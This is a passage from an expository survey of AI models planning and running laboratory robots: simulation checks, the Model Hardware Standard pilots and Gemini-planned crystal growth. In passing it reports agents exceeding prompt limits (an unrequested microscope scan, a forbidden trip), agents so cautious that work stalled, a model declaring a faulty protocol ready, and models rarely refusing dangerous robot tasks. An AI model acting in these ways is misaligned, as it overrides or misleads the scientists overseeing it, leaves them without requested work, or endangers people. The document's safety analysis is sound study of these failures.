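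Language models already draft tools for quantum simulation. In *El Agente Forjador* (2026), an agent writes a new tool when the existing ones aren't enough. Once the tool has passed tests and a second agent has reviewed it, it becomes available for later tasks. A failed test in simulation wastes only computing time, but testing a new tool on an instrument can break a vial or damage a sample. A laboratory would therefore want to try the tool in simulation first and have a person watch its first run on the instrument.

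*Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026) describes a similar compromise between free code and fixed tools on real equipment. Gemini 3.5 Flash writes the control code for each new arrangement of devices and sets out the procedure in a fixed format that software can check before anything runs. Once the code passes validation, the laboratory saves it as a preset, which the machine reuses until the experiment changes.

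## Liquid-handling protocols checked in simulation

A liquid-handling robot moves a pipette over a flat work surface, called the deck. The deck holds racks of disposable tips, containers of reagents, and plates with small wells, often 96 to a plate. Everything on it stays in place unless a person or a robot moves it, so software can work out in advance where every tip and every microliter should be. Software can therefore test a whole program on a simulated robot before the real one runs it, which makes pipetting well suited to program generation.

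A simulation tests only what its builders model, and they may model the robot arm, the plates and the lids but not the liquid.

### From a written method to a real run

A protocol usually starts as a written method, such as the instructions that come with a reagent. A model turns it into structured steps, each with a volume, a source and a destination. The next stages are the deck layout, the code, a simulation and the real run. Each stage reveals different mistakes.

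| Stage | What a check can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Structured steps | Missing volumes, volumes that don't add up, steps in the wrong order | A wrong scientific premise |
| Deck layout | A wrong container, too few tips, a well that will run empty | A reagent that somebody put in the wrong well |
| Code | An unknown device or operation, a missing argument | Valid commands in the wrong order |
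| Simulation | Collisions, closed lids, missing plates, positions out of reach | Anything the simulation leaves out, such as air bubbles |
| Real run | Unexpected force on the arm, errors that a device reports | A degraded reagent, a device that fails without reporting it |

A degraded reagent can pass every check in the table because it has the right name, volume and position. Scientists are most likely to notice it by running a control, a sample whose result they know in advance. A wrong premise is even harder to catch, because the robot may make no mistakes in carrying out the experiment even though it is pointless.

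### Planning a DNA test

In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) took a protocol through all of these stages at Argonne National Laboratory. Their main test was a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. They chose a version with a dye that glows as the copies accumulate, so that a machine could read the result.

Four agents share the planning. The first searches the web for the method. The second turns it into structured steps and assigns the reagents to places on the deck. The third looks for missing information and inconsistent volumes, and the fourth corrects the steps and sends them back for another check. For comparison, the team gave the whole job to a single agent with one combined prompt.

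They tried both arrangements with two kinds of prompt. The constrained prompt supplied the volumes, the well layout and the format of the steps. The open-ended prompt gave little more than the goal, the deck positions and the total volume of each reaction. Five models, all from 2025, each attempted the four combinations with up to three rounds of correction.

GPT-5 produced a correct plan in all four setups. It succeeded on the first attempt with the constrained prompt. With the open-ended prompt, it made mistakes in volumes, reagent transfers and formatting but corrected them within three rounds. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only with four agents and the constrained prompt, after two rounds of correction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash never produced a fully correct plan. In total, 15 of the 20 combinations of model and setup failed. Some plans got worse with correction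 because models added redundant steps, raised volumes to impractical levels or changed steps that had been right.

The team scored each plan by counting correct steps (TP), extra steps (FP) and missing steps (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect plan scores 1. For PCR, the reference was a biologist-checked plan that GPT-5 had written with four agents and the constrained prompt. GPT-5 was therefore guaranteed a perfect score in that combination, and another model could lose points for a plan that would have worked but differed from GPT-5's. This matters less with the constrained prompt, which left little room for correct plans to differ. For the open-ended prompt, the criteria were more practical, such as whether test and control wells were far enough apart to avoid contamination.

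Hsu and colleagues conclude that the four agents did better than a single agent for most of the weaker models. They also write that most models reached acceptable accuracy after two or three rounds, which is hard to reconcile with 15 failures out of 20. They counted small formatting faults as failures, and the weaker models' plans often still had some, which partly explains the discrepancy.

The advantage of several agents seemed clearer on Cell Painting, a much longer protocol that stains different parts of a cell with fluorescent dyes. The order of its staining and washing steps matters, whereas the reagents for this PCR can be added in any order. Single agents often left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order, while the four agents kept the sequence intact. A biologist reviewed the results, but the team gives no scores. The advantage needs a larger test, since extra agents helped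 so little at the microscopes in Delhi and at Zeiss.

### Closed lids and a forgotten seal

A correct plan in English still has to be translated into robot commands. "Seal the plate," for instance, means fetching the plate, carrying it to the sealing machine and starting the machine. Six models translated the PCR plan into a command file for MADSci, the software that coordinates Argonne's instruments. MADSci checks that each robot exists, that it can perform the requested action and that the arguments fit the action.

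Those checks don't reveal a missing step. Five of the six models left out the steps to open the thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, and the plate reader before putting a plate inside. Only GPT-5 got the whole sequence right. Claude Opus 4.1 scored a nearly perfect 0.94, the same as a file with 16 correct commands and two missing ones, even though the arm would have pushed a plate against a closed machine.

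The simulation exposed the mistake before any hardware moved. Hsu and colleagues had built a digital twin of the laboratory in NVIDIA's Omniverse software, with joints and solid surfaces for each instrument. MADSci controls the simulated and real robots in the same way, and only the connections differ. The twin reports unexpected collisions, plates that aren't where the arm reaches for them, and movements beyond a robot's range. The software passes each error to the model as an English sentence, and the model tries again.

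Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two simulation runs because, after one error message, they corrected the same mistake everywhere it occurred. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash needed three because they corrected only the instance in the message and ran into the same problem later in the protocol.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite misread the first error and introduced new ones, but it also passed on the third run. Its protocol still had a serious fault, because it left out the step of peeling the seal off the plate, which the simulation didn't check for. The robots seal the plate before heating it, and the plate reader can't measure the result correctly until another machine removes the seal. A researcher noticed the omission and wrote an error message by hand, and the model then added the step.

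All six models passed the Cell Painting simulation on the first attempt. This is limited evidence that their protocols would work, because the difficult part of Cell Painting is the staining and washing, and the simulation contains no liquid. The team never ran the protocol on hardware because the laboratory has no plate washer or suitable microscope.

The Cell Painting protocol also included a vague instruction, to store a sealed plate at 4 degrees Celsius indefinitely. Five models didn't put the plate in the incubator, whose documentation didn't mention indefinite storage, and wrote a note asking the researcher to arrange the storage. GPT-5 put the plate in the incubator for 24 hours and noted that the researcher could change the time. Both versions can be run, and which is better depends on whether anyone reads the note.

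### Asking a model to check itself

Having a model review its own protocol would avoid the work of building a simulation. Hsu and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving it a flawed plan that would put two plates in the plate reader at once.

The first version of the code repeated the flaw. When the team asked for a review, the model identified the conflict and moved the first plate to a transfer position. The second plate had to pass through that position, so in a second review the model moved the first plate again, back to the pipetting robot. After a third review, the model described the protocol as ready, but the protocol still put plates into closed machines and had the arm turn them the wrong way for some transfers.

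The model could reason about two objects being in the same place, which the plan made fairly obvious. It missed faults that depended on how particular machines open and how the arm holds a plate. The test covered one model and one deliberately difficult plan, and the team doesn't report whether feedback from the simulation would have led the model to a working protocol. Still, the case gives a good reason not to accept a model's own approval as a safety check.

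In the last stage, the team ran a full PCR protocol on the real robots without intervention. The test wells glowed strongly and the control wells stayed dark, consistent with a scientist's results from doing the same test by hand. The dark controls are better evidence of success than the completed run, because DNA carried between wells could have made them glow too.

One successful plate is not enough to establish a success rate. Hsu and colleagues list several faults that their simulation can't detect, including partial or missed dispenses, liquid delivered to the wrong well, and contamination from reused tips. They propose adding cameras or sensors that could stop a run when one of these faults occurs. They also have a researcher check the science, partly because a model may damage the experiment while fixing a collision.

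### The 236-command protocol

Argonne's robots moved only between fixed positions, so the twin didn't have to be accurate to the millimeter. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, used its twin for a harder task. GPT-6 Astra built the twin from photographs, model numbers and device interfaces, then used it to plan how a robot arm should carry plates between instruments.

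The main experiment made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. It varied the acidity and the amounts of two ingredients across a 96-well plate. The system first read the deck layout, the pipettes and the available tips through the robot's interface, without moving anything. It then wrote a Python program for the pipetting and ran it in the manufacturer's simulator, using the simulator version that matched the robot's software.

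The simulation also checked whether the program would run out of tips or water. Based on the published volumes, each row of the plate needs 1.38 milliliters of water, and the paper's methods call for 1.5 milliliters in each source well. With so little to spare, a small change to the recipe could have left the pipette drawing air.

After the review, the system froze the program by recording its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters even one character. The gateway in front of the robot was set to reject any other version. This stops a model from improvising after the check, whereas the Delhi microscope relied only on a prompt instruction not to improvise.

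The program had 236 commands and used 128 tips. That count is consistent with using one set of eight tips for each of the first four liquids, and a new set for each of the plate's 12 columns for the last liquid. The software sent the commands one at a time and confirmed after each that the robot had stopped moving. The robot acknowledged all 236, although an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the right amount of liquid reached the well.

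The arm then moved the plate through 19 stages. It carried the plate to a sealing machine, set it in a holder to regrip it by its short side, and put it into a plate reader. The reader kept the plate at 60 degrees Celsius and measured it every hour for eight hours. The strongest new glow appeared in the two most alkaline rows. In one well, the glow's peak moved from 520 to 560 nanometers, consistent with growing quantum dots.

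Bai and colleagues report only this one completed run. They give no success counts for the plate transfers, so readers can't calculate how often the arm safely moves a plate from the pipetting robot to the reader. They say the next step is to measure performance over repeated cycles.

The published descriptions of the run also conflict on whether the robot dilutes concentrated stock solutions tenfold on the deck or starts with a source plate that already contains them at the lower concentration. A motion check would miss a mix-up between the two. If a person loaded the concentrated solutions for a program written for the diluted ones, every command would still succeed, but the chemistry would be wrong.

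### Where the twin and the laboratory differed

The Toronto group also had the arm load a plate into a chromatography instrument, which separates the substances in a sample. The plate goes into a drawer with less than half a millimeter of clearance on each side. In the twin, opening the gripper fully made a finger hit the drawer's front panel, so the agent planned to open each finger by only one millimeter. Simulation was useful here because the same collision on the real instrument could have bent something.

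The plan for opening the drawer failed in a different way. The gripper was supposed to pull the drawer with magnets, but in physical trials the magnets separated before it was fully open, and the force sensor recorded the loss of load. Only tests on the real drawer could reveal that the magnetic grip was too weak. The agent then went back to the twin, tried other grips in simulation, and settled on hooking one finger behind the panel.

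The twin's positions can also be wrong. In another task, the camera on the robot's arm located a freshly 3D-printed vial holder more than a centimeter from where the twin had predicted it would be on the printer's bed. The robot used the corrected position to pick it up. A program that relied on the twin alone would probably have missed the holder.

Accurate positions matter even more because the arm checks for collisions only while planning in the twin. During the movement, the controller checks the joint limits but not whether something is in the way. If somebody left a bottle in the arm's path after the last update, force sensing would have to stop the arm after contact. In a simulation that modeled the contact, stopping the arm when the force changed by 3 newtons kept the force to 7 newtons after one second, compared with 20 newtons without the safeguard.

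The twin was much better at predicting how liquid moves through a tube. In a separate experiment on real equipment, pumps pushed small packets of liquid through a reactor. The agent used the simple rule that a packet reaches the next sensor once the pump has displaced the volume of tube between the two sensors. For a measured volume of 3.92 milliliters and a rate of 0.78 milliliters per minute, that takes about 302 seconds. The team calibrated the volume on some runs and tested the rule on others, where all 12 transits were within 1.4 seconds of the prediction.

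The paper's list of 11 runs of a light-driven reaction is also the closest this work comes to a success count. One run failed during preparation, and in another the packet broke into fragments. The team scored each run by dividing the signal in the product's region of the spectrum by the signal in the aromatic-ring region. The broken packet had the same recipe as the best run, but its ratio was 0.305 instead of 0.360. The seven runs in the main comparison ranged from 0.299 to 0.360, so a handling fault could hide nearly all the difference between good and bad conditions. The team excluded the broken packet, but an agent that accepted its ratio could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the chemistry.

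### What people still did

Bai and colleagues describe the quantum-dot system as autonomous after a person provides the initial information and approves the plan. People did the initial work of preparing the stock solutions in a fume hood, pipetting them into the source plate, putting the plate on the robot and telling the system what each well contained. The robot could not independently check the contents, so it would have used the wrong solution if someone had mislabeled a well.

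People had more to do during development. They supplied measurements that the sensors couldn't provide and fitted the magnets to the drawer. They also stepped in when agents acted on unconfirmed assumptions, were so cautious that work stopped, or disagreed and repeated the same exchange. Some devices failed without returning an error, and deciding which sensor readings to trust still took human expertise.

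The agents read documents and ran code too quickly for a person to follow every step. The group therefore wants future systems to show researchers the assumptions and conflicting evidence behind a decision. Anyone approving a plan would need this information, because it is hard to tell from a list of 236 commands which ones depend on a guess.

The model was also too slow for the chemistry. Once an agent had found a reliable way to place a plate, the system saved it as a Python script with fixed actions, sensor checks and recovery instructions. The script runs without the model, which takes over again only when something unexpected happens. Runtime control by the model is therefore mostly a way to develop scripts for routine work. The agent could still face its hardest decisions live, because the script doesn't cover those situations.

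### Repeated experiments and a false lead

Some systems also use each result to design the next experiment. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks combined a GPT model with Ginkgo's automated laboratory to work on protein synthesis. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the model could design real experiments and revise them at unprecedented speed. This speed makes checking more important, because a wrong assumption can affect many plates before a person looks at the results.

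Google's VERID framework keeps checking a protocol while it runs. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on Google's announcement, describes a digital twin that continuously tracks the position of the robot arm, the reagent and volume in each well, and the remaining tips. Before sending instructions to the robot, VERID checks that the pipette won't crash, draw air from an empty well or use the wrong container. It also keeps video and a log of actions so researchers can trace problems afterward.

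These checks cover the liquid inventory, which Argonne's simulation left out. How much they catch depends on how the twin gets its volumes, which the report doesn't explain. If the twin only subtracts what each command should have removed, a bubble in the tip will make its record wrong without causing an error. A sensor that measures the liquid could correct the record, as the factory's state tracker corrected a conveyor's false reports.

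In one test, the system designed molecules intended to recognize myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. It seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control showed that the molecule wasn't recognizing myoglobin. The system changed its design rules, and the next round gave better results. Checking tips, volumes or containers could not have revealed the problem, because the robot had apparently measured exactly what the protocol specified.

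The report doesn't state whether the agent or a scientist decided to add the control, which matters a lot for how far the system could work alone. Suitable controls can expose some false leads, so an agent that needs a scientist to suggest them could spend many rounds improving a molecule that doesn't work. 张's account includes no figures from Google on how often the agent added controls itself or needed a scientist to suggest them. Google describes VERID as a research prototype, and scientists still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot.

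## The Model Hardware Standard pilots

Most of the laboratories described so far had to write their own software to connect a model to each instrument. On August 27, 2026, Anthropic previewed a shared way to make these connections, the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). It began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research center in Virginia. Several partners reported on early tests. In the best documented test, at the quantum computing company QuEra, a program written by Claude restored a laser in 695 of 700 trials.

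### Drivers, descriptions and limits

Anthropic proposes the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) for drivers, the software that translates between a computer and a device. An MHS driver accepts simple commands such as "read", which might get a temperature, and "write", which might set one. It also announces the device in a standard format, so an agent can find it on the network. Any model can use the driver through MCP, a command line or a file of code.

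Much of what an operator knows about a machine isn't in its code. The weight of a robot arm, for instance, affects how to move it safely but may appear only in a paper manual. Users write such facts into the driver as plain-language tags, or an agent interviews them about their equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device measures, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Laboratories have had another standard for connecting instruments, SiLA 2, since 2018. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a technical article based on the partners' accounts, MHS differs because its device descriptions are meant for a model to read.

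The limits therefore belong to the device, not to the agent's prompt. It is less clear who sets them. The tags let users describe their own equipment, but QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) refers to limits that the devices declare. This suggests that the manufacturer or whoever writes the driver could set them too. If any of these people enters 800 degrees instead of 80 by mistake, the driver will presumably enforce a limit of 800.

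Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens when a command exceeds a limit. The driver could reject the command with an error, as the electron-microscope tools did when a model sent a command for a tilt of 95 degrees, or it could carry out the largest permitted value instead. An agent can correct a rejected command, but a driver that cut 95 degrees to 80 and reported success would cause a silent fault.

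An agent can also save a series of driver commands as a script that runs without the agent. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had learned how the setup worked. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

### Restoring QuEra's laser

QuEra's computers use lasers to control individual atoms. The laser in this pilot has to hold its frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. Vibration and temperature changes shift the frequency, and several layers of feedback correct it. A large disturbance breaks the feedback's hold on the frequency, called the lock, and the computer stops.

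Turning the controls back to their old positions may not restore the lock. Filters inside the laser favor certain wavelengths, or modes, and the laser can settle into the wrong one. To recover, an operator has to sweep a coarse control far enough to force the laser out of the wrong mode, then ease off to catch the right one. The operator also has to compare the wavelength with an absolute reference, because a laser in the wrong mode is stable and looks locked.

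QuEra had already automated recovery from common disturbances. For more severe ones, four specialists wrote a script that followed the steps a person takes at the bench. noze reports that it worked 58 percent of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. (QuEra says the specialists spent two to three weeks on it, but noze says several months.)

The company then gave the problem to Claude but did not report which version it used. Four instances of the model worked on a testbed with about $700,000 of equipment. One proposed a change, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the laser, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change next. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight.

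Claude's biggest change was to replace the specialists' fixed sequence with a decision tree that read the instruments first. If the frequency had barely moved, for example, the script adjusted only one or two controls. By morning it was succeeding 96 percent of the time in development, in about six seconds.

QuEra's engineers set the scope, reviewed the agent's steps and decided what would count as proof. More than once, a laser specialist stopped the agent from pursuing an idea that looked right but wasn't. Claude couldn't diagnose problems with the physical hardware, according to noze. It also often waited for a person to confirm actions it considered slightly risky, so some experiments stayed paused overnight. QuEra preferred this to an agent that wasn't cautious enough.

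### What the 99.3 percent measures

In the final test, the team disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each. The disturbances included a blocked beam, mechanical vibration, electrical noise, and small and large jumps in frequency. The trials were blind, so the script had to determine what had gone wrong from the instruments alone. It could report success only if the laser was locked and its wavelength matched the target.

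| Method | Success rate | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, by hand | not reported | 5–10 minutes |
| Specialists' script | 58%, trials not reported | about 150 seconds |
| Claude's script, in development | 96%, trials not reported | about 6 seconds |
| Claude's script, final test | 99.3% (695 of 700) | 0.9–5.4 seconds if the wavelength hadn't changed, about 10–14 seconds for the hardest cases |

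Claude wrote the script before the 700 trials and took no part in them, so this is a case of program generation. The 99.3 percent figure measures how reliably one fixed program handles seven known kinds of disturbance on one laser, not how reliably Claude would run the laser live or how often it would write an equally good program if it started again. QuEra's longer account clearly distinguishes between the program running the laser and Claude running it live, but its press release (QuEra, 2026) credits "the AI agent" with the recoveries.

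The improvement from 58 percent is harder to interpret. noze writes that the final test used the same randomized set of disturbances, but it isn't clear whether "the same" refers to the tests of the old script, Claude's development runs, or both. The two percentages are a fair comparison if the old script faced the same disturbances. But if Claude developed its script on those disturbances, the test doesn't show how the script would handle an eighth kind of disturbance.

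QuEra attributes all five failures to a single unidentified condition of the test rig, not to the script's logic. They still belong in the total, because lasers at customers' sites will also encounter bad conditions. The script didn't report success in any of the five, and the laser was locked again before the next trial. QuEra doesn't break the results down by type of disturbance. If all five failures followed the same type, the success rate for that type would be 95 percent.

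The laser also jumped to a wrong mode 43 times on its own during the pilot, because the testbed was in a working laboratory with people walking past. The script recovered it every time. These faults are better evidence than staged ones of how the script would do in practice, although they were all of one kind. As of August, QuEra had not yet put the script on its live machines.

### Tuning the laser with the model in the loop

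QuEra also asked Claude to make the lock steadier by adjusting twelve feedback settings that affect one another. This time the model kept making decisions during the run, so the result is better evidence about runtime control. According to noze, Claude ran 363 experiments over 16 hours and reduced the remaining error to 1.55 millivolts, from the 15.7 a specialist had achieved. QuEra reports a fivefold reduction in frequency noise, which may be a different measurement. The laser then held its lock for about 19 hours without supervision, whereas before it had lost the lock 1.6 times an hour.

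A tenfold improvement on the measure that the agent was optimizing could overstate the benefit, so the specialist tuned the laser again from scratch, and the team compared the manual settings with Claude's on an instrument that hadn't been used in the optimization. The two were indistinguishable across most of the range. But the manual settings had left a resonance near 220 kilohertz that the specialist's usual instruments didn't show, and Claude's settings reduced it about a thousandfold.

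It evaluated about 12,500 settings. Some broke the lock, but the system detected this each time and restored the earlier settings. In a second overnight run at another wavelength, Claude reduced the lock's noise to about a tenth of its starting level. Trial and error is much better suited to a laser than to a protein sample, because a bad setting does the laser no lasting harm.

### Bubbles at Genentech

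The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a standard test that measures the total protein in a sample. The test uses a pipetting robot, a robot arm and a plate reader. Claude had to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a common laboratory protein, by comparing its transfers with an expert's on the same plate.

Claude chose flow rates of about 140 microliters per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, and Genentech's automation experts considered both reasonable. The typical difference from the expert's transfers was about eleven times as large for the protein as for water (0.181 compared with 0.016; noze doesn't give the units). Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid.

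Claude got stuck when the protein solution formed bubbles, which distort both the volume the pipette draws up and the final optical reading. It treated the error like a software fault and retried in the same well with different settings. Each attempt stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The experts had to explain that the cause was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into a set of reusable skills.

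A saved lesson helps the next time bubbles appear, but not with a physical problem that nobody has explained yet. Anthropic presents the case as an example of a general weakness in Claude, which has learned about the physical world from text and images and still needs expert oversight of its spatial and physical reasoning. Genentech's test was a proof of concept, and neither Anthropic nor noze reports the number of runs, so there is no success rate to compare with QuEra's.

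### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a pipetting robot, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras, which were spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. The arm received commands through files placed in a folder, and the plate reader could be operated only through windows on a screen. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists*, reports that equipment without a programming interface can't connect directly to MHS, so the Carnegie Mellon team wrote its own drivers. The drivers and the software to coordinate them took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's installation.

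The team then created six faults on purpose:

- a missing plate
- a plate turned the wrong way
- a plate reader that was busy
- a disconnected camera
- a device that the network couldn't reach
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is the pilots' most direct evidence that the safeguards work, but the test was small. noze mentions no repeated trials, so each fault may have occurred only once.

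None of the six was a command beyond a numerical limit, so the test doesn't show how a driver handles one. All six were also present before the run began, and some check could detect each one. A plate that slips from the gripper halfway through a run, or a plate reader that reports a measurement it hasn't made, would be a harder test.

The same team used the system to measure how a biological response changes with the dose of a substance, and ran these experiments about three times faster than before. The first run used concentrations up to 200 micrograms per milliliter, but the signal saturated and the fitted curve matched the data poorly (an R² below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Without human involvement, the agent discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration, ran a fresh plate and accepted the result. Saturation is a good reason to repeat a measurement, but an agent that repeats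 experiments until the curve looks right could also discard a real effect, so a laboratory would want to keep the data from rejected plates.

### Shared state at Janelia and Tetsuwan

The standard grew out of an idea by Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia. Every device writes its current state into one table in the computer's memory, and any program can read it. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) describes how Bast used MHS to steer a microscope across a sample of neurons, change its depth and take side views in real time.

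Virginie Ruetten, who studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress, had a microscope that needed seven programs from different vendors that had to be started in a fixed order. The shared table replaced those programs, and adding a camera now takes her minutes instead of several days.

An agent could use the table in the same way as the tracked state in the simulated factory, but the table is only as accurate as the devices' reports. The Janelia accounts describe the time saved on integration and give no error rates.

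Tetsuwan Scientific, which makes software for automated biology laboratories, used MHS in a DNA test for pollution in a California creek. Its protocols don't name particular machines. A scientist can ask for five minutes at 15,000 revolutions per minute, and the software finds a suitable centrifuge on the network and converts the request into that machine's settings.

Tetsuwan's system also ran into bubbles, in a tube that the robot arm was holding. After a camera detected them, the system looked for other connected devices and sent a message proposing to move the tube to the centrifuge and spin it gently. This was much better than the Genentech agent's initial response, perhaps partly because the camera had identified the problem, while Genentech's agent had to infer it from an error message. As with the other pilots, one successful example doesn't show how often the system would respond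 correctly.

The company did publish counts for a separate project, a model that predicts how precisely a pipette will dispense, based on 9,143 dispenses of four liquids. The model's predictions were about 12 percent more accurate than the manufacturer's specification and came closer in 31 of 45 runs. noze gives a p-value of about 0.001, meaning that a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times if neither method were better. A simple sign test on 31 wins out of 45 gives about 0.016, so Tetsuwan may have left out ties. The result is still probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published p-value implies.

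### The case for limits in the driver

A limit in a prompt works only if the model follows it, and models sometimes don't. One of the Stuttgart agents planned a trip that its prompt ruled out, and the microscope agent in Delhi started a scan that nobody had requested. A limit in the driver applies regardless of the model or the wording of the request, and it also applies to scripts that run without a model, like QuEra's.

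Recent robot tests strengthen this argument, although none used MHS. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a specialized robot model controlled real robot arms. Researchers asked the models to carry out five deliberately dangerous tasks. They recorded only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.

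A model may also cause harm unintentionally by misreading the scene. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved safely in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations that would expose failures, so these rates don't predict how often such failures would occur in a home.

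Other groups have also put safeguards outside the model. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes a system from Duke University and the National Quantum Laboratory in which a model writes its own control code for trapped-ion experiments, with a safety gate to protect the hardware.

### Permitted actions that are dangerous together

The knife example also shows the weakness of driver limits. A robot arm could hand a knife to a toddler without exceeding its permitted speed, force or reach. The driver has no information about who is in front of the arm, so it would not block the movement.

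The same problem arises between devices. A heater may be allowed to reach 90 degrees and a valve may be allowed to close, but heating a sealed vessel can burst it. Two controllers can also react to each other, one heating and the other cooling in ever larger swings, while each stays within its limits. The simulated collisions with closed machines at Argonne were of this kind.

Repeating a permitted action can also do damage. Each of Claude's retries at Genentech could have been within the pipette's limits even as the sample got worse. A limit on retries per well would have helped, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

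Interlocks cover some of these cases. An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met, such as a lid being open. QuEra lists interlocks among the safeguards that MHS enforces, and the Carnegie Mellon system's check for a busy plate reader works similarly. But people have to write these rules, and the work grows quickly as instruments are added. Six instruments make 15 pairs, and some accidents involve three devices. A shared table like Janelia's could supply the information for such rules, but not the rules themselves.

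Another option is to check the whole plan. In a demonstration by Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation software, a robot arm couldn't fetch a tube rack because someone had left it in the wrong place. The scheduling software prompted Claude for a diagnosis and a remedy, then assessed the remedy and replanned the run to carry it out. This is a vendor's demonstration of a single fault, and the scheduler can reject a bad remedy only if it has the information to identify it as bad.

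It is hard to judge how far MHS itself can express rules across several devices, because Anthropic had not published the specification when it announced the preview. Two days later, noze could find no official code, compatibility test suite or written security model. Companies have begun to build on the preview anyway. MBF Bioscience, for example, is adding MHS support to ScanImage, its software for laser-scanning microscopes. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the standard since August. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source and release its safety findings from the preview at the same time.

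## A crystal-growth furnace planned by Gemini

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Google experiments in which Gemini models planned the growth of crystals only a few atoms thick. Three semiconductors grew at the first attempt. When the team tried to reproduce a fourth material, only 11.5 percent of the runs worked at first, mainly because the furnace leaked. After repairs, 68 percent worked.

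A growth run can fail because the recipe is wrong or because the furnace doesn't perform as expected. Both produce a bad sample, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether the planning or the furnace was at fault.

### Why recipes transfer badly between furnaces

In chemical vapor deposition (CVD), hot gases react and leave a thin solid layer on a surface. To grow molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), a researcher typically puts molybdenum oxide powder and sulfur in a quartz tube, with a flat wafer, the substrate, nearby. These starting materials are the precursors. The furnace heats the tube until they turn to vapor, and a stream of gas such as argon carries the vapor to the substrate. The overall reaction is:

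2 MoO₃ + 7 S → 2 MoS₂ + 3 SO₂

The sulfur dioxide leaves with the gas. If the conditions are right, the MoS₂ spreads out as a monolayer, one sheet of molybdenum atoms between two sheets of sulfur atoms. These monolayers are semiconductors, and researchers hope to build very thin transistors from them.

A recipe lists amounts, positions, temperatures, gas flows and times, but the same numbers produce different conditions in a different furnace. In a tube twice as wide, gas at the same flow rate moves a quarter as fast on average, because the cross-section is four times as large. Shifting the sulfur by a centimeter can change its temperature, and therefore how quickly it evaporates. The powders are also gradually used up during growth and are hard to replenish, so the mixture of vapors drifts. Researchers can spend weeks or months adapting a published recipe to their own equipment.

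The papers often leave out numbers that would help. In *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?*, Correa, Silva and colleagues (2026) found 173 publications on MoS₂ and CVD that used words such as "reproducibility" or referred to statistical analysis. Most were about the reproducibility of finished devices, and only one thoroughly assessed the growth process. Correa, Silva and colleagues ask whether the process is inherently hard to reproduce or just badly described. Their checklist for a usable description includes the tube's diameter, the distance between the precursors and the cleaning of the glassware.

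A language model trained on these papers has the same gaps. Google DeepMind similarly says that models in general have the knowledge in papers and textbooks but lack the craft that scientists acquire through years of practice and failure.

### Three semiconductors at the first attempt

Google's team tried to get around the missing details by describing the furnace, a semi-automated one they had built themselves, to the model. The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026) reports in *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* that they told the model what equipment and chemicals the laboratory had and how the furnace was built, but not how to do the experiment. The model chose the gas flows, the temperature curve, the amounts of each precursor and where to put everything.

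The planning system was Co-Scientist, a group of Gemini agents that Google had introduced in February 2025 to generate hypotheses. For the semiconductors, the team used Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons at length before answering. Deep Think produced a recipe within minutes and translated it into instructions that could control the furnace directly, so no scientist had to program the settings by hand. The model appears to have made its choices before the furnace heated up, so this is closer to program generation than to runtime control.

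MoS₂, molybdenum diselenide (MoSe₂) and tungsten disulfide (WS₂) all formed monolayer crystals in their first run. The procedure took about an hour. The researchers had never grown MoSe₂ or WS₂ on this furnace, so the model couldn't have copied their old settings for those two. At least five repeat experiments confirmed the results, although Jiqizhixin doesn't specify whether that means five per material or five in total.

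A successful run is more informative than a failed one, because it shows that the recipe and the furnace were both good enough. But three materials and a few repeats can't establish a high success rate. If each recipe worked only half the time, all three would still succeed at the first attempt one time in eight. A recipe that works 55 percent of the time would succeed in all five of five runs about one time in 20.

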